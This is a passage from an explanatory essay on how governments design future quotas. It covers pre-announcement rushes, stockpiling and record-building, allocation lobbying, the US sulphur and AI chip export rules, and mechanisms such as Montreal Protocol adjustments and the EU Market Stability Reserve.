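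The comparison rules out causes that affected all of Kiribati's waters, such as tuna prices. The result also held after adjusting for sea temperature, which affects where tuna go. The study had no direct data on fish stocks or captains' expectations, so some local change in the autumn of 2013 might explain part of the rise. If reserves covered 30% of the sea and every announcement triggered a similar rush, the study estimates that the share of overfished fisheries would rise temporarily from 65% to 72%. This estimate extrapolates from a single reserve.

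The rush is odd because, in theory, boats keep entering an open fishery until nobody makes a profit, which should leave nothing to rush for. McDermott and colleagues offer several explanations: the fishery may not have reached that point yet, Kiribati restricted access, and some fleets knew the area much better than others. The last explanation has some support, since each fleet increased its fishing roughly in proportion to what it had done there before. South Korean boats dominated both before and during the rush.

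The US government announced the Northeast Canyons and Seamounts monument in the Atlantic in 2016, about two months before it excluded tuna boats. Several boats appeared inside the area during those months, although none had fished there at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. But *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* finds that fishing rose just as much near the monument as inside it, because tuna were plentiful in the region that autumn. The squid and mackerel seasons did not overlap with the notice period, so those boats could not rush to fish before the closure. Short notice may have helped prevent a rush, but one closure with good fishing nearby can't prove it.

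### Stocking up

A limit on buying or importing something encourages people to buy it early. In 2014 the EU adopted a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbon refrigerants, which limited how much companies could place on the EU market from January 2015. The quota for 2015 equalled the average for 2009 to 2012, then fell to 93% of that level in 2016 and 63% in 2018.

Imports jumped in 2014, and the European Environment Agency, which collects the companies' reports, linked the jump to the coming quota. If use had stayed at the 2009 to 2012 average, the quota would have been short by 7% of a year's use in each of 2016 and 2017 and by 37% in 2018. A stockpile of about half a year's use, imported before the law applied, would have covered all three years. Until 2017, importers could also bring in gas inside new air conditioners without using the quota. The stocks in effect delayed the date when the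 quota began to bind, and prices stayed fairly low at first, then rose several-fold as the 2018 cut approached.

Chip buyers also have an incentive to stockpile before restrictions take effect, though they have less time. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese internet companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of AI chips from Nvidia, partly because they feared new US export restrictions. Nvidia was to deliver about $1 billion of the chips that year and the rest in 2024. In October 2023 the US government extended its controls to these chips, which blocked most of the orders. The controls applied to shipments, so an order protected the buyer only if the chips had already shipped. Stockpiling therefore depends on how fast sellers can deliver as well as on how much notice buyers get.

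The American government has also tried giving no notice. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under the earlier rules. Because the rule applied at once, Nvidia had no time to adapt and took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Buyers had no time to stock up either.

A stockpile does no harm until somebody uses it, unlike the extra oil or fish. It then weakens the quota in its strictest years, by an amount that regulators may not know. Chips lose value in storage faster than gas does, but a company that buys them early can use them immediately and keep using them after the limit starts.

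### Building a record

Governments often give each holder a share of the quota in proportion to past use. If the years used to measure that use (the reference period) are still to come, each extra unit a holder uses in those years also brings it more allowances later.

Suppose a government fixes a quota at 90% of an industry's present use and will divide it according to each firm's sales over the next three years. If a firm with a tenth of the market sells one extra tonne in each of those years while its rivals' sales hold steady, its yearly allocation rises by about 0.81 tonnes. The gain is less than 0.9 tonnes because the extra sales also raise the industry total used to calculate its share. If allowances are worth $5 a tonne for ten years, the firm gains about $40, ignoring interest, so it can lose up to about $13 on each of the three extra tonnes and still come out ahead. But its rivals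 have the same incentive. If all firms expand in the same proportion, their shares don't change, and the industry has used more and lost money without any firm gaining allowances.

The October 2016 Kigali agreement, which added hydrofluorocarbon refrigerants to the Montreal Protocol, created a similar incentive on a large scale. For China and most other developing countries, the limit depends on average use in 2020 to 2022, and the freeze began in 2024. Countries knew more than three years ahead that higher use in those years would give them a higher cap. China later divided its production quota among manufacturers by their output in the same years. The trade press reported that Chinese producers expanded and sold some gases below cost during the reference period, and that prices recovered after it ended. Excess capacity and the pandemic also held prices down, so the reports don't show how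 much of the expansion was a race for quota.

Fisheries managers have a standard remedy for this problem. When a regional council in the US starts to consider limiting access to a fishery, it can publish a "control date" to warn that fishing after that date may not count towards a future share. For Alaskan halibut, the council voted for individual shares in late 1991 and based them on landings from 1984 to 1990, so boats could not increase their shares by racing to catch more fish after the vote.

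Countries' shares of a fish stock are harder to protect in this way, because no regulator can declare that the latest catches won't count. Iceland caught almost no mackerel before 2006 and more than 100,000 tonnes in 2008, and then claimed a substantial share of the stock. The catch grew partly because mackerel had moved north into Icelandic waters, but it also gave Iceland a record to support its claim.

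### Reducing the rush by design

The simplest remedy is to choose reference years that ended before anyone proposed the quota. The American sulphur law based its first plants' allowances on their fuel use from 1985 to 1987, a period that ended two years before Bush's proposal, so no plant could burn more coal to gain a larger allocation. The EU's refrigerant law used 2009 to 2012, and the Commission proposed it only in November 2012. However, old reference years favour firms that have since shrunk over firms that have grown, and the growing firms will complain.

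Notice also starts earlier than legislators tend to think. Coal companies' share prices fell when Bush unveiled the sulphur proposal in June 1989, more than a year before it became law, according to research that Di Maria and colleagues cite. Fishing boats in the Phoenix Islands reacted to talk of a closure, and McDermott and colleagues recommend shorter design periods for marine reserves for this reason. Years of debate before a decision add to the rush without giving firms the definite limit they can plan for once the decision is made.

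Limiting use instead of purchases removes most of the reward for stockpiling, because a company needs an allowance to use a product no matter when it bought it. A quota on chip-hours, unlike one on chip sales, would cover chips a company had already stockpiled. Use can be hard to measure, however. Refrigerant laws limit supply because customs officers can count imported gas cylinders, but nobody can count every leak from every refrigerator.

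A limit on use doesn't stop people from using more before it starts, so the government needs some limit from the first day. In the oil example, a first-period cap of 50, which is what owners would have sold anyway, prevents the rush entirely. Owners sell 50 units in the first period and 30 in the second, leaving 20 in the ground. The early cap makes nobody worse off compared with having no quota, so it should meet less resistance than an early cut. The strict stage can still come years later, once firms have replaced their equipment.

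Such a holding cap has to cover the same activity as the later limit. Kiribati already took part in a scheme that limited the total days some tuna boats could fish in its waters, but the scheme let those boats move their days into the Phoenix Islands and left out the large longline fleet. The holding cap must also start with little warning, or people will rush to act before it takes effect. If use is growing quickly, a cap at today's level already restricts it, so the government has to forecast how use would grow without a cap and set the holding cap to follow that path. Such forecasts are prone to error.

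## Dividing the quota and the lobbying that follows

Once a government has chosen the size and starting date of a quota, it has to decide who may use how much of it. It can hand out allowances in proportion to past use, give every holder the same number, sell them at auction, or let officials decide case by case.

Suppose three power companies together emit 100 million tonnes a year, and a cap of 90 million is about to bind. Under the cap, an allowance costs €50. Company A emitted 60 million tonnes a year in the reference period and emits 40 million now. Company B has grown from 30 million to 40 million. Company C opened after the reference period and emits 20 million. The table shows the free allowances each company would receive minus its current emissions, in millions.

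| | By past use | Equal shares | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | +20 | −10 | −40 |
| Company B | −10 | −10 | −40 |
| Company C | −20 | +10 | −20 |

The cap forces the companies to cut 10 million tonnes, which costs them less than €500 million a year, while the allowances are worth €4.5 billion a year. Company A alone is €3 billion a year better off if the government divides the allowances according to past use than if it auctions them. Companies can therefore have more to gain from lobbying over how the allowances are divided than over the cap itself.

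Each method leads to different lobbying. If shares depend on past use, companies argue about which years count and ask for adjustments for years when a plant broke down. If those years are still to come, companies may also rush to build a larger record, as Chinese refrigerant makers may have done. If shares are equal, companies argue about who counts as a holder, since Company A could split in two and claim two shares.

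An auction avoids the fight over who gets free allowances, but every user has to pay, so companies that would have accepted a free allocation may oppose the quota itself. They will also want exemptions, or a say in how the government spends the money. In the American sulphur programme, Congress used auctions only to supplement free allocation. The EPA held back 2.8% of each generating unit's allowances, auctioned them, and returned the money to the owners.

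When officials have discretion over how to divide a quota, the lobbying shifts to them. For the EU's first emissions trading period, the British government drew up a provisional allocation from official projections of emissions, then issued a different final one after firms had appealed. The economist Ashwin Rode compared the two and found that, for a given provisional allocation, firms with financial ties to members of the House of Commons received larger final allocations.

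Corporate influence also seems to have affected how the United States allocated sulphur allowances. *Lobbying for Emissions Allowances* measures this influence by companies' political donations and finds that the interests of power companies' shareholders shaped the distribution, because free allowances offered shareholders a windfall.

### What a distant loss is worth

A firm that discounts at 8% a year values a €100 million loss ten years away at about €46 million today. The figure is smaller if the firm doesn't know whether it will be among the losers. The table compares a firm that is certain to lose €100 million with one that has a one-in-five chance of losing it.

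| Years until the loss | Value today, certain loss | Value today, one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | €32 million | €6 million |
| 10 | €46 million | €9 million |
| 5 | €68 million | €14 million |
| 2 | €86 million | €17 million |
| 0 | €100 million | €20 million |

Suppose a firm faces the one-in-five chance of losing at ten years and learns five years later that it will definitely lose. Its stake rises from €9 million to €68 million. The passage of time alone raises the stake by about half, and the news multiplies it by five.

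Suppose that spending €1 million on lobbying lowers the chance of the quota surviving by two percentage points. For a firm certain to lose, this is worthwhile once the loss is less than about nine years away. For a firm with a one-in-five chance of losing, it is never worthwhile, because the expected gain is only €400,000 even just before the loss. So a distant quota with uncertain losers should meet less opposition than a near one.

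But delay also reduces the present value of the supporters' gains. If they discounted at 8% too, the balance between the two sides would not change. Delay helps a quota pass if the public is more patient than companies. At a 3% discount rate, a benefit of €100 million in ten years is worth €74 million today. Delay also helps if politicians get credit as soon as they announce the quota.

Delay gives opponents time to seek repeal. In most democracies, a quota due in ten years has to survive two or three national elections. If each election carries a one-in-five chance of repeal, the quota has a 64% chance of surviving two and a 51% chance of surviving three. A law that passed because its opponents had not yet noticed their losses is especially vulnerable, since they will notice before the quota binds. Supporters can organise in the same years, but only if some of them already have something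 to lose.

### Who gained from the American sulphur law

The 1990 sulphur law is a test of the idea that a distant limit passes more easily when it is unclear who will lose, because its losers were easy to identify. Congress named the generating units that had to comply first. Officials expected allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year once the programme was fully running.

*The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) used the EPA's records to work out what each state would have received under simpler rules. Both men knew the process from the inside, as Schmalensee had helped prepare the Bush administration's proposal and Joskow later advised the EPA on the regulations.

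For 1995 to 1999, the basic formula gave each generating unit allowances for 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the fuel it had burned in 1985 to 1987. From 2000 the rate fell to 1.2 pounds, or the unit's actual rate if that was lower. About thirty special provisions adjusted this later allocation. One applied to small, dirty units whose owner had fewer than 78,000 customers and between 250 and 450 megawatts of a certain type of capacity. It benefited two units belonging to the city of Springfield, Missouri. Another covered states with more than 30 million kilowatts of capacity and population growth above 25%, and only Florida qualified.

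These favours loosened the cap only slightly, because Congress included a "ratchet" that scaled nearly all the later allocations down to a fixed total. Each special provision therefore reduced nearly everyone's allocation. The ratchet eventually removed about 9.6% of the allowances, though most people involved had expected less than 5%. Under the ratchet, negotiators mostly asked for more for themselves rather than for cuts to a rival's allocation, because the gain from a cut would have been shared with the whole country.

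In the first five years, Ohio, Indiana and Illinois received 6 to 7% more than the basic formula would have given them and accounted for 93% of all the gains. These states had high emissions, and their representatives held useful committee seats. Congress also set aside 3.5 million allowances for plants that installed scrubbers, which helped mines selling high-sulphur coal.

The later allocation had the opposite result. West Virginia received about 94,000 fewer allowances a year (18%) than it would have under the average of three simpler rules. Pennsylvania lost 88,000 (14%), while California gained 62,000, which tripled its allocation. Generating units that were already clean received 864,000 allowances a year, although they had been emitting only 363,000 tons.

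The states that lost had been powerful. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Representative John Dingell of Michigan had blocked acid rain laws for most of the 1980s, but once a law was certain to pass, they could not win a larger share of the allowances for the high-emitting states. Byrd's proposal to compensate coal miners who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote.

Joskow and Schmalensee suggest that the dirtiest states gave up later allowances to get more early ones, and that coal-mining states cared more about miners' jobs than about allowances. The evidence for a trade between periods is weak, since Georgia did badly in both and Illinois did well in both, though one would expect such a trade if politicians discount the future heavily. Large states with close elections tended to gain, while seats on the relevant committees mostly did not predict which states would.

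The final division of allowances was probably hard to beat in a vote. Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes in which members of Congress backed whichever rule gave their state noticeably more allowances, and the actual division defeated the plausible alternatives. The law passed even though the likely losers could see their losses years ahead, so a law like this can pass with known losers if enough other states gain.

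### The lobbying over a climate bill

The Waxman-Markey bill would have required American emissions to fall 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. The heaviest cuts were decades away, but companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. That was about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010.

Lobbying records show how much a company spent but not which side it was on. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, inferred each company's side by comparing its share price with the bill's odds in the prediction market that Norman and Schlenker also used. If the share price tended to rise when the odds rose, investors expected the company to gain from the bill, and if it tended to fall, they expected a loss.

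Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, although the two sides spent similar amounts, according to DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds*. Meng and Rode modeled lobbying as a contest and estimated that the combined effect of both sides was to lower the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. They put the expected climate damage from this drop at $60 billion.

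The 13-point estimate depends on the contest model and on betting-market odds that may have been wrong. The finding that opponents lobbied more effectively relies on fewer assumptions. Their advantage may reflect the American legislative process, in which opponents can stop a bill at any stage. The study shows heavy lobbying before any cap would have applied, but it can't show whether a later start would have calmed the opposition, since Congress considered only one timetable.

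Meng and Rode calculate that the government could also have raised the bill's chances by choosing more carefully which firms got free permits. Because lobbying has diminishing returns and opponents lobby more effectively than supporters, a free permit should help the bill more when it goes to a likely opponent. The sulphur law's extra allowances for Ohio, Indiana and Illinois worked this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

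### Holders who defend the quota

People who own tradable allowances lose money if the government loosens the cap. Suppose a company has saved 10 million allowances at €40 each, and a proposal to issue more would lower the price to €25. The company would lose €150 million, so it has good reason to fight the proposal. A rival that must buy 10 million allowances a year has good reason to support the proposal, because it would save €150 million a year.

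While the cap is loose, many firms hold saved allowances and few need to buy. As the cap tightens, firms use up their savings and more of them become buyers, so the quota loses defenders as pressure to loosen it grows. If unused allowances expire each year, no firm has savings to defend in the early years. Auctioning allowances also gives the treasury and whoever receives the revenue a stake in a high price.

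A permanent share of a catch limit can have a similar effect. A boat owner with a right to 2% of every future catch benefits if the stock grows, which is a reason to accept a lower limit today. An owner who may have no share next year has no such reason.

Congress stated in the sulphur law that allowances were not property and that it could cancel them without compensation. The EPA still allocated them for years beyond 2010 so that firms would treat them as lasting. Joskow and Schmalensee expected this to make the allocations politically hard to change, even if new information showed that the cap was at the wrong level. Holders can therefore protect a cap whether it is strict or too loose.

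Power companies with saved sulphur allowances found after the 2008 court ruling that their protection was weaker than it looked. Allowance holders may deter a legislature, but they can do little if a judge finds the trading system unlawful.

### Leaving the division for later

Sometimes governments agree to act but leave the limits to a later negotiation, as they did at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009. Beccherle and Tirole (2011), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, ask what countries do while they wait. In their model, two regions each choose a policy now, such as how much clean equipment to build, and bargain over emissions later. After the bargain, each region's payoff is

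own payoff without a deal + α × (joint payoff with a deal − joint payoff without one)

where α is the region's bargaining power, from 0 to 1.

Suppose α is one half for both regions. Without a deal each would get 30, and with one they would get 100 together. The deal adds 40, which they split equally, so each ends up with 50. Now suppose region A builds coal plants before the deal. Without a deal, the plants' pollution would reduce B's payoff to 20 and leave A's at 30. The plants also reduce the joint payoff with a deal to 96. The deal then adds 46, so A gets 53 and B gets 43. Building the plants raises A's payoff by 3 and lowers the joint payoff by 4.

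Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship and describe two further incentives. Because a region's final payoff depends on how well it would do without a deal, it invests partly as if the talks will fail, and a region that expects to emit freely has less use for clean equipment. Also, if each extra tonne does more harm than the last, a region that commits itself to high emissions pushes the others to cut theirs.

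In Beccherle and Tirole's model, delaying the negotiation always leads to higher emissions afterwards than an immediate deal would. In some cases emissions are even higher than if the regions had never negotiated. Governments also hand out too many allowances that firms can save for later years, because this commits their regions to higher emissions if the talks fail. Beccherle and Tirole therefore advise countries that can't yet agree on a strict treaty to agree at least on limits to banking and to the advance sale of allowances.

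This result is theoretical and applies to limits that are still open to negotiation. If governments settle a quota's level and division when they adopt it, and holders believe the settlement will last, holders gain nothing by worsening their position. If holders expect renegotiation, they face the same incentives as Beccherle and Tirole's regions.

### The American chip rule

The US government issued a rule dividing a limit on AI chip exports among countries in January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, called it the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the aim was that "the world's AI runs on American rails". BIS wanted to keep the most advanced models in the United States and allied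 countries and to control sales elsewhere.

The text of the rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorts countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | 790 million units of processing performance each for 2025 to 2027 |
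| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Licences normally refused |

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, counts as about 15,800 units, so each country in the middle group could receive roughly 50,000 H100s over three years. A country that gave the US government security assurances could receive up to twice as many.

Every country in the middle group thus had the same allocation, which came to one chip for every 11 people in Malta and about one for every 29,000 in India. BIS counted only chips licensed from the start of 2025, so every country began with its whole allocation unused, however many chips it already had. A country buying 10,000 H100s a year would not have reached its limit by the end of 2027, while one buying 25,000 a year would have reached it after two years. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United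 Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a rate that would have used up the country's basic allocation in about five weeks.

The national allocation did not cap the total number of chips in a country, however. A data-centre company that met BIS's security conditions could get its own allocation in each country, starting at the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and rising to 320,000 by 2027, more than six times the national figure. Companies from the United States and its close partners could apply for a broader approval that let them put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the partner group and 25% across all such countries, though American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore install 70,000 in a single country.

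None of these chips counted against the national allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most buyers could also receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. In practice, the 50,000-chip quota applied to larger buyers that BIS had not vetted, and it pushed them to use American cloud companies or adopt stricter security.

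BIS described the allocations as a three-year roadmap that would help industry plan, but set none for after 2027. A country that wanted a larger allocation later had reason to start bargaining early.

### Who objected

The rule took legal effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. BIS explains in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted to give those affected time to study the rule and comment on it. The public comment period also closed on 15 May, and BIS had received 67 comments by 17 May.

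Companies objected before the deadline. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, attacked a draft days before publication, arguing that the rule would shrink the market open to American firms and hand business to Chinese ones. Nvidia said the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming computers without making anyone safer. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had rushed the rule out just before a change of president without properly consulting industry.

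Governments objected mainly to the group they were placed in. The rule treated only ten of the EU's 27 members as close partners, and the European Commission said the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. Anthropic backed the rule in April 2025 and asked the US government to lower the amount that buyers could get without a licence.

On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS's announcement repeated the critics' arguments. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, according to Kharon, a sanctions research firm.

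### What came after

BIS promised a replacement but, as Baker McKenzie noted, gave no date and no indication of its contents. On the day of the withdrawal, the bureau instead issued three guidance documents, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). They covered the use of American chips to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips. None set an allocation for any country.

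Policy then moved towards promoting sales. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (White House, 2025), an order to encourage other countries to adopt American AI. The Commerce Department launched the resulting programme on 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The programme selects packages of American AI products and promotes them abroad. The department accepted proposals from April to the end of June 2026 and planned to decide on each complete proposal within 60 days of receiving it, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The government negotiated chip sales to the Gulf states country by country.

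Some limits on quantity remained. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, on condition that shipments there stayed below half of what American customers received. The limit therefore rises when American customers buy more.

### Lobbying or a change of government

The withdrawal came two days before the rule would have applied to anyone, and its official reasons closely matched the industry's complaints. The change of government between January and May probably explains the withdrawal better than lobbying does, because the Biden administration had heard several of the same complaints and published the rule anyway.

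The new administration would probably also have opposed the rule whatever companies said. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, and the chip rule also dated from the Biden administration, late in its term. Nvidia did not always get its way either, since the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on its H20 chip only a month before withdrawing the rule.

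On the other hand, officials left the rule in place for almost four months, and Reuters reported in late April that they were considering changes to it, including a system of agreements between governments. If they had made up their minds in January, they could have dropped it then. The compliance date seems to have forced a decision, and companies and foreign governments had the whole period to influence that decision.

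The change of government was probably necessary for the withdrawal, and the objections probably helped determine its timing and stated reasons. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, as Meng and Rode tried to do for the climate bill, and with only one case there is nothing to compare.

The rule also had few defenders with money at stake. Countries could not sell their unused allocations, so a government that bought few chips lost nothing when the limit disappeared. Because BIS had created the rule without a vote in Congress, new officials could stop it with a press release and an instruction to staff.

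## Writing the rules for changing the quota

Drafters can make a quota harder to abandon than the American chip rule by deciding in advance who may change it, when, and on what grounds. These rules matter even if every later government shares the drafters' goals, because a government that wants low emissions may still prefer to loosen its own cap once the cap starts to bind.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why a government may not keep to its best plan. They call a policy consistent if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done. The best overall plan often fails this test, because people act now on what they expect the government to do later. Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and nobody would if they were sure it would not build dams. But people know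 that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build. Economists now call this problem time inconsistency.

The same thing can happen to a distant cap. Suppose an industry emits 100 million tonnes a year, and the government announces a cap of 60 million that starts in ten years. Clean plants built before then would cut 30 million tonnes a year at €100 a tonne, nearly all of it construction cost. Any further cut would require closing factories, which costs €180 a tonne. The government values each tonne avoided at €150. The table shows the yearly benefit to the country, in billions of euros, when the cap is due to start. "Loosened" means that the government raises the cap until no factory has to close.

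| | Cap kept at 60 | Cap loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Firms built clean plants | 6 − 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 | 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 |
| Firms built nothing | 6 − 7.2 = −1.2 | 0 |

In both rows, the government does better by loosening the cap. If firms have built the clean plants, those plants will run anyway, and keeping the cap only adds closures that cost more than they are worth. If firms have built nothing, keeping the cap means closing enough factories to cover the whole 40 million tonnes.

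Firms can work this out too. If the cap holds, an allowance costs €180, and the clean plants cost €3 billion and save their owners €5.4 billion a year. If the government loosens the cap, allowances are worth nothing and the owners lose the €3 billion. So firms build nothing, the government drops the cap, and the country ends up with zero instead of 1.2. Firms would build only if they thought the cap had at least a 56% chance of surviving (3 divided by 5.4).

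The government in this example is neither corrupt nor short-sighted, and real governments have further reasons to loosen the cap. *Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) lists lower energy prices, redistribution and winning elections. But the problem disappears if the government values a tonne at more than €180, because it would then keep the cap in either row. The problem also shrinks if breaking one promise makes later promises less believable. According to GSDRC's summary of work by Brunner and colleagues, firms believe a policy when the government's expected gains from keeping it exceed its gains from breaking it, so a useful device has to change the incentives of future governments.

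Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that Congress could legislate tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. With the same delay on changes to a quota, a government could not loosen the cap in time to relieve firms before the next election.

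### Who may change the quota

The EU can change its emissions cap by ordinary legislation. The European Commission has to propose the change, which then needs a majority in the Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the population. Changing the cap is therefore harder than withdrawing a rule is for an American agency. But loosening the cap takes the same majority as tightening it, so the procedure protects the cap only as long as the political balance stays roughly the same.

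Economists have suggested giving the decision to an independent body, as many countries do with interest rates. *After monetary policy, climate policy* (2014) cites a 2013 proposal by Germany's Council of Economic Experts for a "certificate central bank" to stabilise carbon prices. Ottmar Edenhofer, a climate economist, points out in Stiftung Mercator's *Why a European carbon central bank* that an independent body with discretion would require a change to the EU treaties. The politicians who set it up could also change its mandate, which would limit its independence.

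The Montreal Protocol uses a more original rule. Under Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), member countries can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers without ratifying anything new. The steps are:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all members at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
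3. The meeting tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, including those who voted against it, normally six months after members receive formal notice.

The 1987 version gave more power to large users because its two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of total consumption. The amendment text published by UNEP replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among all other countries.

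Members used the procedure almost at once. The table shows how much of the main CFCs, the best-known ozone-destroying chemicals, developed countries could still use under successive versions of the quota, as a share of their 1986 consumption.

| Year | Agreed in 1987 | Adjusted in 1990 | Adjusted in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1998 | 50% from July | 15% | 0 |
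| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect in March 1991, a little over eight months after the London meeting that adopted them. The same meeting added new chemicals to the treaty, which required an ordinary amendment. The amendment took effect in August 1992 and bound only the countries that had ratified it.

The procedure suits an anticipatory quota because governments can adopt an easy limit and tighten it when they know more. Members have used adjustments almost entirely to tighten, so investors in substitutes for CFCs had little reason to fear a looser schedule, though the treaty does not rule one out. The voting rule is largely untested because members have adopted adjustments by consensus. An outvoted country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would then face restrictions on trading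 the controlled chemicals with the remaining members, which is probably a large part of why countries stay. A quota without a similar penalty for leaving could lose members the first time a majority outvoted them.

### Defaults, expiry dates and reviews

Drafters also choose what happens if nobody can agree. Under the original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the 50% cut in CFCs would apply unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. A few large users therefore could not stop the cut by refusing to agree. The EU's emissions cap has a similar default, since it falls every year unless legislators change the law.

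Defaults can also depend on events. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed that the emissions cap fall more slowly from 2036, by 1.7% a year, assuming that the EU will buy emission cuts abroad. The yearly fall would be 2.7% if not enough good-quality foreign credits were available, according to *Out of balance* (Graichen, Gores and colleagues, 2026). The Commission would report on this in January 2033. The weakness is that somebody has to judge whether the credits are good enough, and by then industry will have planned for the slower fall.

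An expiry date ends the quota unless legislators renew it. It reassures opponents and makes adoption easier, but removes much of the reason to save allowances or invest for later years. California's carbon market had clear legal authority only until 2020. In May 2016, with its future in doubt and a lawsuit challenging the auctions, firms bought only about 11% of the current allowances on offer. Legislators extended the market to 2030 in July 2017, and the next auction sold out. An expiry date also lets anyone who can block renewal end the policy, as happened with the rule that spread the Antarctic krill catch between areas.

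A scheduled review keeps the quota in force but sets a date for reconsidering it. The states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative used its planned 2012 review to cut their oversized cap by 45%. A review can also create uncertainty. In 2011 the British government set a limit on emissions for 2023 to 2027 and, after a dispute between ministers, promised to review it in 2014. The review left the limit unchanged, but investors had spent three years not knowing whether it would change. Drafters can reduce this uncertainty by stating in advance which evidence would justify a change.

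### The Market Stability Reserve

A formula can adjust the quota without a vote. The EU's Market Stability Reserve has done this since 2019. It responds to the surplus, which is roughly the allowances issued since 2008 minus the emissions they had to cover and the allowances held in the reserve. The Commission publishes this figure every year and adjusts the following auctions accordingly. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the rules as of June 2026.

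| Surplus at the end of the year | What happens to auctions over the 12 months from the next September |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve takes in 24% of the surplus |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes in the surplus minus 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | No change |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million |

The surplus at the end of 2024 was 1,148 million allowances, so 24% of it, about 276 million, went into the reserve instead of being auctioned. A year later the surplus was 1,023 million, which is in the second band, so the reserve will take in 190 million from September 2026 to August 2027.

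The 1,096 million threshold prevents a sudden jump in the reserve's intake, because both formulas give 263 million at that surplus. In the reserve's first years, the 24% rate applied to any surplus above 833 million, so one extra allowance could raise the intake from zero to 200 million.

Since 2023, the reserve has not only postponed auctions but also cancelled the allowances it holds above a set level, 400 million under the rules above. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) puts the total cancelled so far at more than 3 billion, over two years of the system's emissions. A drawback of banking is that firms can eventually use the surplus from a loose early cap, but cancellation removes much of that surplus when it is large.

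In the second band, if a factory cuts an extra tonne and saves the allowance, the surplus rises by one and the formula moves one more allowance into the reserve. If the reserve is already full, that allowance is eventually cancelled, so the early cut lowers total emissions instead of letting someone else emit the tonne later. Above 1,096 million, the reserve takes in only 0.24 of an extra allowance in the first year, though it continues to take in more in later years for as long as the surplus stays high.

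An early announcement can also increase the supply of allowances. If a government announces that it will close its coal plants in 2035, firms expect allowances to be less scarce after that date. The price falls today, so firms emit more now and save fewer allowances. The surplus shrinks, the reserve takes in less, and more allowances reach the market than without the announcement. How far this offsets the benefit of closing the plants depends on how long the surplus stays above the threshold.

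The reserve is also slow, because the surplus on 31 December 2025 determines auctions until the end of August 2027. Its formula counts allowances as surplus regardless of why firms hold them. A power company may need them to cover electricity it has sold three years ahead, while a steelmaker may hold them because demand for steel has collapsed.

Legislators can also rewrite the formula. They set the intake rate at 12%, then doubled it before the reserve began to operate. In October 2026, negotiators agreed to raise the cancellation level from 400 million to 700 million. A formula saves legislators from voting every year, but they can change it with the same majority they need to change the cap.

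### Harvest rules in fisheries

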